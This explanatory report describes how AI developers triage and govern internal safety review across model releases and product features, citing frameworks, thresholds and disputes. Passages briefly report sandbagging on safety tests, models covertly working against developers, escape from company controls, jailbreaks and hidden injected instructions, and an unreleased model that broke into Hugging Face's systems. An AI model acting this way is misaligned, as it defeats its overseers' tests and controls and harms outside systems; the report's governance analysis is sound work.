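# How AI developers allocate internal safety review across deployments

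## What is internal safety review, and who carries it out?

In an internal safety review, an AI developer's own staff assess whether a planned deployment is acceptably safe. Deployment means making a model, or a feature built on one, available to users. It is called internal deployment when those users are the developer's own employees or automated systems, often before any public release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all run some form of review and have published at least an outline of it. Such oversight is standard in company safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists internal and external accountability among the features these policies share.

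Developers launch more models, features and internal tools than their safety staff can study closely, so someone has to decide how closely to review each one and in what order.

### One launch, from proposal to release

Suppose a developer has trained a new model, and a product team wants to turn it into an assistant that reads a customer's email and books travel. While the team is still designing the assistant, the company's engineers start using the model to write code. This internal use is already a deployment, even though no customer has seen the model.

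The product team then describes its assistant to a central review team, the safety or risk staff who handle launches from many product teams. It usually fills in an intake questionnaire, a form whose answers determine the launch's risk level. The reviewers triage the assistant, which means deciding its priority relative to everything else waiting for review. They also ask questions, run tests and may require changes, such as making the assistant ask before it pays for anything. Someone then approves or refuses the launch. After release, staff watch for misuse and faults.

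A blocking review must end in approval before the deployment can go ahead. A non-blocking review runs alongside the launch or after it, as the monitoring does here. It can lead to a repair or a withdrawal, but it cannot delay the launch. Blocking reviews take up product teams' time, which leads teams to complain but also gives them a reason to answer reviewers' questions. Non-blocking reviews take less time, but they catch some problems only after users have encountered them.

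Real developers place such gates at several points. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Under that scheme, the invented model would have to pass one gate before the engineers used it and another before customers did.

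### A model, a feature and internal use

The model, the travel assistant and the engineers' coding each need their own review, because approval of one settles little about the others.

Reviewers ask what a new model could do at worst, either when used by a capable and hostile person or when acting by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model (one among the most capable) that the company plans to release, but only for risks of "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

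When a developer reviews a new feature, the underlying model is already familiar, so the review focuses on who will use the feature, whose data it will involve, and what it can do without asking for permission. Most features come nowhere near the threshold of severe harm. Under OpenAI's framework, an existing model must be examined again if its deployment conditions change so that earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are letting customers train the model further, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and adding significant new features. Other parts of OpenAI's safety work, which the framework mentions only briefly, deal with lesser harms.

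Internal use is the easiest of these to overlook, because no launch announcement prompts a review. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers some of it. The framework applies to significant agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) that only employees use, if they substantially extend what AI systems can do. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 2026, OpenAI argues for an even earlier check, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls the full version of this an aspiration.

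### Who reviews, who decides and who oversees

OpenAI has published an unusually explicit chain of responsibility. Under the Preparedness Framework, every covered model first goes through automated tests. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders from several functions. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. For models over a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the protections against each route to severe harm and gives an estimate of the remaining risk. SAG then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions.

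The CEO, or a person the CEO designates, makes the decision. OpenAI adds that leadership can decide without SAG's participation, so that SAG cannot "filibuster" a launch. Leadership also appoints SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. The review is therefore blocking in that a covered launch needs someone's approval, but the reviewers cannot veto it. The influence of SAG's objections depends on how often leadership overrules them, and the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing that number.

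Parts of this text are now out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no model at "Critical", the higher of its two capability thresholds, and that it expected to revise the framework before it had one. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By November it was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates Critical in cybersecurity, according to the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the newsletter writer thezvi. OpenAI still names both SAG and the board committee in its November post, but in looser terms, saying that determinations "may be" reviewed with SAG.

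OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules. Under the framework, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversees the largest risks for EU purposes. OpenAI commits to documenting why it accepts the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning might no longer hold. The state of the staff beneath these committees is less clear. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

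Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could release a model that may have crossed a capability threshold only after staff had written a report on its safeguards and both the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, had approved the release. Anthropic also had to notify its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, rebuilt the policy around published risk reports and safety roadmaps, so the 2025 procedure may not match the current rules in detail.

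Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an appropriate governance body must approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold (a test result chosen to give warning before the model reaches a dangerous level of capability). The framework gives three examples of such bodies: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Before a model at the dangerous level can be generally released, such a body must also approve a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Because the councils are only examples, joined by "and/or", an outsider cannot tell which of them would rule on a given launch.

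Microsoft spreads review across the company. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents, led by President Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott, that holds quarterly oversight meetings. "Champions" inside the product groups help teams apply the company's internal standard day to day. The Office of Responsible AI runs a separate programme for "Sensitive Uses", such as a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare. The people in charge report regularly to a committee of the board.

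Meta's Risk Review grew out of its privacy review and covers all kinds of products, whether or not they use AI. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, describes a review of privacy, safety, security and legal requirements that teams complete before launch. In most cases, an AI system does the first review and human experts check its accuracy. Protti does not say who settles disputes between product teams and reviewers.

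| Company | Examines the launch | Has the last word | Oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or the CEO's designate | Board's Safety and Security Committee; the board can reverse decisions |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receive notice |
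| Google DeepMind (February 2025 framework) | Staff who run the evaluations and write the safety case | A governance body, such as one of three named councils | AGI Safety Council, which periodically reviews how the framework is working |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI for Sensitive Uses; governance experts and the responsible-AI community for other generative AI | Not named in its description of the reviews | Responsible AI Council and a board committee |
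| Meta | AI first pass, then human experts | Not named by Protti | Not named by Protti |

The rows describe somewhat different activities. The first three cover rare decisions about very capable models, while the Microsoft and Meta rows describe a routine process that also handles ordinary product launches. Microsoft has a separate framework for frontier models, and OpenAI and Google also ship ordinary features, so the absence of a type of review from a company's row is weak evidence that the company doesn't do it.

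### Principals, agents and local information

Economists describe arrangements like these in terms of a principal, who wants a task done, and an agent, who does it and has their own information and interests. Delegation means letting the agent decide, either freely or within limits the principal sets.

One person can be both an agent and a principal. A safety lead at OpenAI who sits on SAG is an agent of the executives, who appointed her to weigh evidence on their behalf and can overrule her. She is also a principal to the product teams, because she relies on them for a complete and honest account of what they are about to launch. She has to persuade executives who may care more than she does about the launch date, and get information from product teams that have little reason to volunteer it.

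Local information is what a product team knows about its launch that central reviewers can learn only by asking or checking. Suppose that in testing the travel assistant once obeyed an instruction hidden in a stranger's email, or that a late change gave it access to saved payment cards. The team's engineers would know this, but the reviewers would learn it from the questionnaire only if it included a relevant question and the person filling it in thought the matter worth mentioning.

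Central reviewers also have useful knowledge, because they see many launches and may know that a similar feature failed in another division. Microsoft's embedded champions are attractive because they can carry knowledge both ways between central reviewers and product groups. However, their position is awkward because they may answer both to a product group that wants to ship and to central programme staff who want the standard applied. Economists have formally modelled the trade-off between deciding centrally and delegating.

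### Why reviewer time is scarce

The number of launches is growing faster than the number of experts who can review them. OpenAI gave this as one reason for rewriting its framework in 2025. It could now improve and deploy models more often, so it needed automated tests that kept pace, along with occasional deeper investigations to check that those tests were still measuring the right thing. A deeper investigation may need biologists, a laboratory or an outside firm, and none of these scales with the number of launches.

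The numbers are larger at the product level. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and Protti recalls experts spending hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. Using software to handle the forms frees experts to work on novel and high-impact cases, but this way of allocating review works only if the software correctly identifies novel cases. Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in the year to June 2026, while its red team, the specialists who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, carried out a little over 100 operations in 2025. The periods differ and an operation need not correspond to one launch, but red teaming, the most thorough form of examination, still reaches only a small minority of launches.

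Reviewers are scarce partly by choice. OpenAI's framework makes leadership responsible for both the final launch decision and resourcing the safety work, so the people held up by a slow review also decide how many people are available to speed it up. More reviewers would help up to a point, but they would still depend on product teams for information about each deployment.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

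Nearly everything above comes from the companies' own documents, which are good evidence of what a company has committed to but much weaker evidence of what happens in a busy week before a launch. Some companies also publish totals, which show that a review process exists and roughly how large it is, but not how often reviewers turn back a launch. Microsoft's figures for pre-release review, for example, don't include how many launches reviewers refused or delayed, or how long teams waited.

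OpenAI commits to documenting the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Employees can request a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. For major deployments, OpenAI also publishes an account of the tests and reasoning. The public evidence therefore overrepresents launches that went ahead. Refusals to deploy seldom become public, and the exceptions tend to be well known. For example, OpenAI acknowledges holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

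Leaks, former employees, journalists and courts supply some of the missing information, but each has a slant. For example, people seldom leak accounts of reviews that went smoothly. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports one side's account, in which the state alleges that some 80 incidents showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If the case goes forward, it could make internal review records public, which no company has done voluntarily on any scale.

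Outside assessors are a newer source of safety review. The same month, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, giving them access to some internal models, data and staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes the terms for Apollo, which will put six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect this. Its assignment does not cover how OpenAI's reviewers divide their hours among launches.

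## Which model releases must be reviewed, and how deeply?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for sorting model releases before anyone examines them in depth. Staff first decide whether the framework covers a release, then use test results to place it above or below a capability threshold. A release outside the framework may still go through ordinary safety testing, but the company has not promised to give it the full assessment. Most of the evidence comes from the text of the frameworks, while the companies' replies to critics show how they interpreted the rules when their handling of a particular model was disputed.

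### How a release comes within OpenAI's framework

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires OpenAI to assess a new or updated deployment if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that threshold. The second condition keeps the workload manageable. Once staff have built and tested protections against a risk, such as the misuse of a model's knowledge of biology, a later model at the same capability level can often launch with the same protections. OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new protections.

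The framework covers new frontier models, major new agents and changed deployment conditions. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones), but only if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly and significantly. According to a footnote, if OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already placed below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures.

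Suppose a developer tests its flagship model, finds it below High, and then releases a cheaper distilled copy and a version tuned for legal work. The developer can apply the flagship's result to both unless there is reason to think they are much more capable. If it then lets customers fine-tune the flagship, the model may need a new assessment even though the developer hasn't changed it, because customers could train it to do things the original tests didn't cover.

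The rule for small updates is somewhat circular. Staff should assess an update if its capabilities have jumped unexpectedly, but an assessment is how they would find such a jump. In practice, somebody has to notice it first in routine benchmarks or ordinary use. OpenAI leaves ambiguous cases to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model. It does not describe how these cases reach SAG, so the people who first decide that a model is unremarkable have considerable influence over what SAG sees.

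### Which dangers count

OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: staff can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: staff can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the framework's bar for severe harm.
4. Net new: people could not already cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
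5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI lists five others for further research, including long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and sandbagging (performing worse on safety tests than in real use). These five have no High or Critical thresholds, but some affect how staff handle the tracked areas. For example, if a model sandbags, testers must find a way around it or assume a conservative upper bound on its true ability.

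The second criterion is convenient for reviewers, who can't apply a threshold they can't measure. But it also means a serious danger can stay off the main list because the science is immature.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list it had tracked under the previous version for a different reason. It concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. The company now handles those risks through usage rules, monitoring and investigations of misuse. A model far better than its predecessor at changing people's minds would not need a full assessment under the Preparedness Framework for that reason alone.

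### High and Critical

OpenAI defines High capability as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical capability as opening an unprecedented route to such harm. It defines both levels more concretely for each area.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic training meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat through connected tools with no human involved |
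| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks on such targets from only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |

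In general, a High rating requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. For all three areas, the 2025 text adds that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what protection would meet a Critical standard.

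The previous version also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in how the framework operated. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that nearly every decent model would now be at least Medium, but defends the lower levels because they gave people a scale for thinking about how dangerous models were becoming. OpenAI's reviewers can still see the underlying scores, so the change mainly affects outsiders, who can no longer tell a model just short of High from one far below it.

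A more serious criticism concerns the requirements for models above the threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the new structure more sensible than the old one but objects that the safeguards sections don't state a level of assurance, and so commit the company to little. The objection seems to fit the text, which lists kinds of evidence that could support a safeguard, such as attempts by experts to break it, but sets no general pass mark. Two reviewers could therefore agree that a model is High but disagree about how much more testing it needs before launch.

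### Quick tests for every covered model, deeper studies for some

Every covered model goes through what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests using tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability itself. Before the tests, staff choose an indicative threshold, a score at which the model may have reached High or Critical. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the initial idea to release. They check whether the model can supply sensitive information, such as how to fix a failed laboratory step, and whether it can use relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online.

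The testers try to measure the most a determined adversary could get out of the model. They use its most capable settings and the best available supporting software, and they test a version that rarely refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

If a score is over the indicative threshold, SAG still weighs the quality of the tests and any other evidence before deciding. If the score is under the threshold, SAG may recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deep dive. OpenAI gives no interval for the periodic deep dives meant to check the automated tests. The framework therefore guarantees the quick automated tests for every covered model but leaves the more resource-intensive deep dives to SAG's discretion.

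OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that some of the quick tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that a model has it. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

This caution saves reviewers time because OpenAI can apply the High safeguards without finishing a long laboratory study to find out whether they are necessary. The burden shifts to the product team and its customers, who get a more restricted model. A Critical rating imposes a much larger burden because it also affects development.

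Astra, the first OpenAI model to receive a Critical rating in cybersecurity, went through both stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level, based on evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. After more tests, it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

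OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that even the provisional rating led the company to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, not only during training and evaluation. The company also kept many Astra workloads paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. It estimates that the new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a higher classification makes ordinary work more expensive as well as slower.

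### Has OpenAI published its new framework?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework by the beginning of December 2026. On 18 August it said that it would "evolve" the framework but gave no publication date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already in progress. OpenAI wanted an approach that covered training as well as deployment, because models had become dangerous enough to cause trouble during development and testing.

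Six weeks later OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and in November it still used the old labels. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company had rated its new security model Critical, up from High for the previous one, and released it to a small group of vetted customers.

The 2025 document therefore still contains the published definitions, but OpenAI has announced many of the newer requirements in blog posts. For instance, OpenAI set out the safeguards for critical capabilities in its September post on Astra. The current requirements for a Critical model are thus spread across several places.

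The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an OpenAI essay that suggests a different kind of capability threshold for the whole industry, based on perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. A value of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next pieces of text. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the test at the first one would focus on whether people could still monitor the model.

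Perplexity takes little compute to measure and doesn't depend on anyone having anticipated a particular danger. But it would miss much of what the 2025 scope rule covers, because giving an existing model new tools or releasing its weights can greatly change the risk without changing its perplexity.

### When a model needs another assessment

The Frontier Governance Framework deals more directly with models already in use. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks, but the newer document sets a much lower threshold for harm. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address this better than testing before it.

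For models under the EU rules, OpenAI must update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think that events have undermined the case for accepting the risk. Further training, a new integration or a serious incident could each do this. The company also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable frontier models. It does not consider an update necessary in any of three situations:

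- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice.

The second exemption saves staff from writing a report on a model just before its successor arrives. It could matter a lot at a company that releases models every few weeks. But customers often keep using the old model after the new one appears, and by then it may no longer be among the "most capable" models that the six-monthly check covers.

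Between full assessments, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" evaluations to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report. It might do so when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from which these arrangements come, is firmer. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to complete a full risk assessment before they place a covered model on the EU market, and to run lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points they define in advance. The Code suggests basing these points on factors such as elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or wider user access. An advantage of triggers based on time or compute is that they don't depend on anyone suspecting a problem first.

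To treat a model as similarly safe or safer, a signatory compares it with a reference model whose risks it understands well. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios or score meaningfully higher on relevant light-touch benchmarks, and the signatory must not know of any other difference that would foreseeably raise the risk. This is a stricter version of the presumption in OpenAI's footnote about distilled models, because the signatory has to make the comparison before relying on the earlier result.

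The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Signatories must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code doesn't set a number of reviewers per launch, but a signatory that left its review team severely understaffed would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement.

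Anthropic's 2025 policy set numerical triggers for review. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if its effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) had reached four times that of the last model to have one, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must explain how the new model changes the analysis. One report can cover several models, which saves staff repeated work, but someone must judge whether a new model is significantly more capable.

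Google DeepMind has made a similar change. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, it assesses a new frontier model before the model's first external deployment, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

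A compute trigger is easy to check, but it can miss important increases in capability. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. Triggers based on judgement can catch such increases, but they also allow a company to decide, under pressure to launch, that a model isn't new enough to require review.

### Disputes over what a model counts as

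On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A company spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT the following month, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, defended the decision by saying that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting and did not surpass the intelligence of o3, a stronger OpenAI model.

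Critics pointed out that GPT-4.1 was better than its predecessors at some tasks, particularly coding. OpenAI's reply is reasonable if a system card only needs to report new extremes of capability, but weaker if it should also tell customers about the model they are using.

OpenAI published its current framework the day after it launched GPT-4.1, and o3 was the first OpenAI model launched under the new rules, according to its system card. It is unclear whether the new framework would have changed the outcome for GPT-4.1, since OpenAI promises to publish its results only for "major deployments". OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 internally, but its judgement that the model was not at the frontier was enough by itself to leave outsiders without a system card they could use to check.

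The argument over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro centered on the label "experimental". Google made the model available in late March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Before the card came out, a Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the company had already done safety testing, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

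Some policy researchers found the card too sparse when it came out. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking international safety commitments. Google said that it was meeting its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

An experimental label can be a sensible way to limit a release while staff learn more. It is a weaker reason to delay documentation when many people can already use the model. The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google labeled experimental, before they could read its model card.

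The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model of February 2026, involved much higher stakes. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI then violated California's SB 53 by failing to apply the safeguards its framework required against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions).

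That law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The law lets each developer define its own capability thresholds, but penalties can reach $1 million per violation, so unclear wording in a developer's framework can become a legal problem.

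The disputed sentence is in the framework's table of thresholds. At the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. In the next column, it describes the risk that a model could escape the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Responding to the complaint, OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both capabilities. Based on proxy tests, it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the necessary autonomy, and it said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

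OpenAI's position makes some sense as safety reasoning, because a model that can't act for long without direction has fewer ways to do serious damage by itself. But the framework already covers this argument by listing a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that can support a misalignment safeguards case. It also calls for a misalignment safeguards report whenever a model is High in any tracked area. Together, these passages suggest that low autonomy should make the report easier to write but doesn't remove the need for it. The critics therefore seem to read the framework more accurately, though this doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

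Another dispute arose in July 2026 after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the model qualified as Critical under a plain reading of the framework. It had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several previously unknown flaws. A lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, agreed and asked whether OpenAI disputed that classification.

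Those facts fit parts of the Critical definition well, especially the part about carrying out an attack without human direction. Whether they meet the full definition depends on how well defended the targets were and whether the strategy was novel, which are matters of judgement under the framework. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's specific questions. In August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, but Axios distinguishes Astra from the model in the break-in, so the announcement was not an answer to the critics either.

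## How are thousands of product features sorted by risk?

Most product launches fall outside the frontier frameworks but can still hurt people. Examples include an email summariser, a support chatbot for one bank, or a change to how an app recommends videos. Microsoft and Meta both start with a questionnaire, and software uses the answers to set how much human attention each launch gets. The evidence on Microsoft comes almost entirely from its own report. The evidence on Meta also includes leaked documents, a public argument about what they mean, and legal orders requiring the company to review its products.

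### Microsoft's questionnaire

A Microsoft employee who wants to release a generative AI feature first answers a few factual questions. Software then applies the company's rules for categorising risk and directs the employee to the matching requirements. Microsoft rewrote those rules in the past year, partly so that people with no background in AI risk could get a first idea of how risky their launch was.

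Asking for facts produces more consistent answers than asking for opinions. Two honest engineers might disagree about whether the travel assistant from the first section is "high risk", but they should agree about whether it can spend money. Whoever wrote the rules then decides how risky that is, and can apply the same standard to every team. But the rules can only account for facts that somebody thought to ask about.

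Microsoft has core requirements for every AI model, platform service or application, and scenario requirements for particular cases, such as frontier models, agents, or systems that hold long personal conversations and remember them. The travel assistant would have to meet the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents. A companion chatbot would instead come under the policy on sensitive interactions, which requires extra protection for young users and techniques to stop the system from behaving too much like a person. Microsoft can add a scenario for a new kind of product without rewriting the rules for everything else.

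The product team then assesses the risks and documents its work in central software, with help from governance experts. Microsoft has added quality controls to check that the assessment suits the launch. Microsoft doesn't report how often those checks change a launch's risk level, which would be the best indication of how well the questionnaire works.

The nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in the year to June 2026 average almost 50 a week. It is hard to tell how closely anyone examined them. Microsoft says in one passage that it "conducted pre-release reviews" for these features and products, and in another that employees submitted the cases for expert guidance. The second description could cover anything from a short exchange to a long investigation.

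### When a launch counts as a Sensitive Use

Some launches also need a separate review under the Sensitive Uses programme. A launch qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any one of the following:

- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert system in a factory might;
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras with computer vision in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

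The inclusion of misuse matters, because a team can't avoid review by describing only what it intends customers to do.

The programme received more than 450 cases in the same twelve months, roughly a quarter of the over 1,900 it has handled since 2019. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features, including systems that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

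Microsoft's summary also gives 30% as the agentic share of the 2,500 generative AI cases. Both figures could be right, but the detailed account of the reviews supports only the one for Sensitive Uses. Microsoft doesn't say how much the 450 Sensitive Uses overlap with the 2,500 generative AI cases, and a Sensitive Use need not involve generative AI, so dividing 450 by 2,500 (18%) doesn't give the share of generative AI launches that are sensitive.

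The company's red team works on an even smaller scale. It ran more than 100 operations in calendar year 2025, though that was about one and a half times the previous year's total.

One of Microsoft's examples of a Sensitive Uses review is Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars inside a customer's Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft says Cowork qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities, although none of the three criteria mentions agents. Reviewers seem to treat the ability to take actions as a sign of risk in itself.

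The Sensitive Uses team and the red team identified the main risks, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a system's safeguards), malicious instructions hidden in outside content, and inaccuracy. The product team then built its own tests for these risks and added safeguards. For example, Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. Microsoft offered Cowork through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

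Copilot Health answers questions using people's medical records and data from their wearable devices. More than 250 licensed clinicians evaluated it, and the team then released it first to selected American adults, because its research before release had covered only that group. A high-risk label at Microsoft can therefore lead to extra tests, design changes and a slower release. However, Microsoft chose both examples, and both ended in a launch.

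The company also started an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 for capabilities, such as memory, that raise risks its formal policies may not yet address. Questionnaires work least well for these launches because nobody has yet written the relevant questions.

### Meta's "instant decision"

Until 2025, people conducted almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews. Integrity reviews cover problems such as violent content and falsehoods. A product team could not send an update to billions of users until risk assessors approved it. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments.

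Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but people still review some projects, such as when a project involves new risks or its team wants more feedback.

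Meta's process gives software work that reviewers used to do and gives product teams some of the reviewers' authority. The headlines were about the software, but the shift in authority may matter more. Even with a very good questionnaire, the product team itself would confirm that it had made the required changes, and NPR reports that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

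Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, youth risk and integrity. Both accounts can be true if Meta automates only low-risk changes within those areas, such as a new font in a feature for teenagers, but not if it treats whole sensitive areas as routine. Outsiders can't tell which is happening without seeing the rules.

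Meta also said in an internal announcement that decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with its European headquarters in Ireland. NPR suggested that this could partly insulate European users from the changes, but it doesn't establish that a person would review every European launch.

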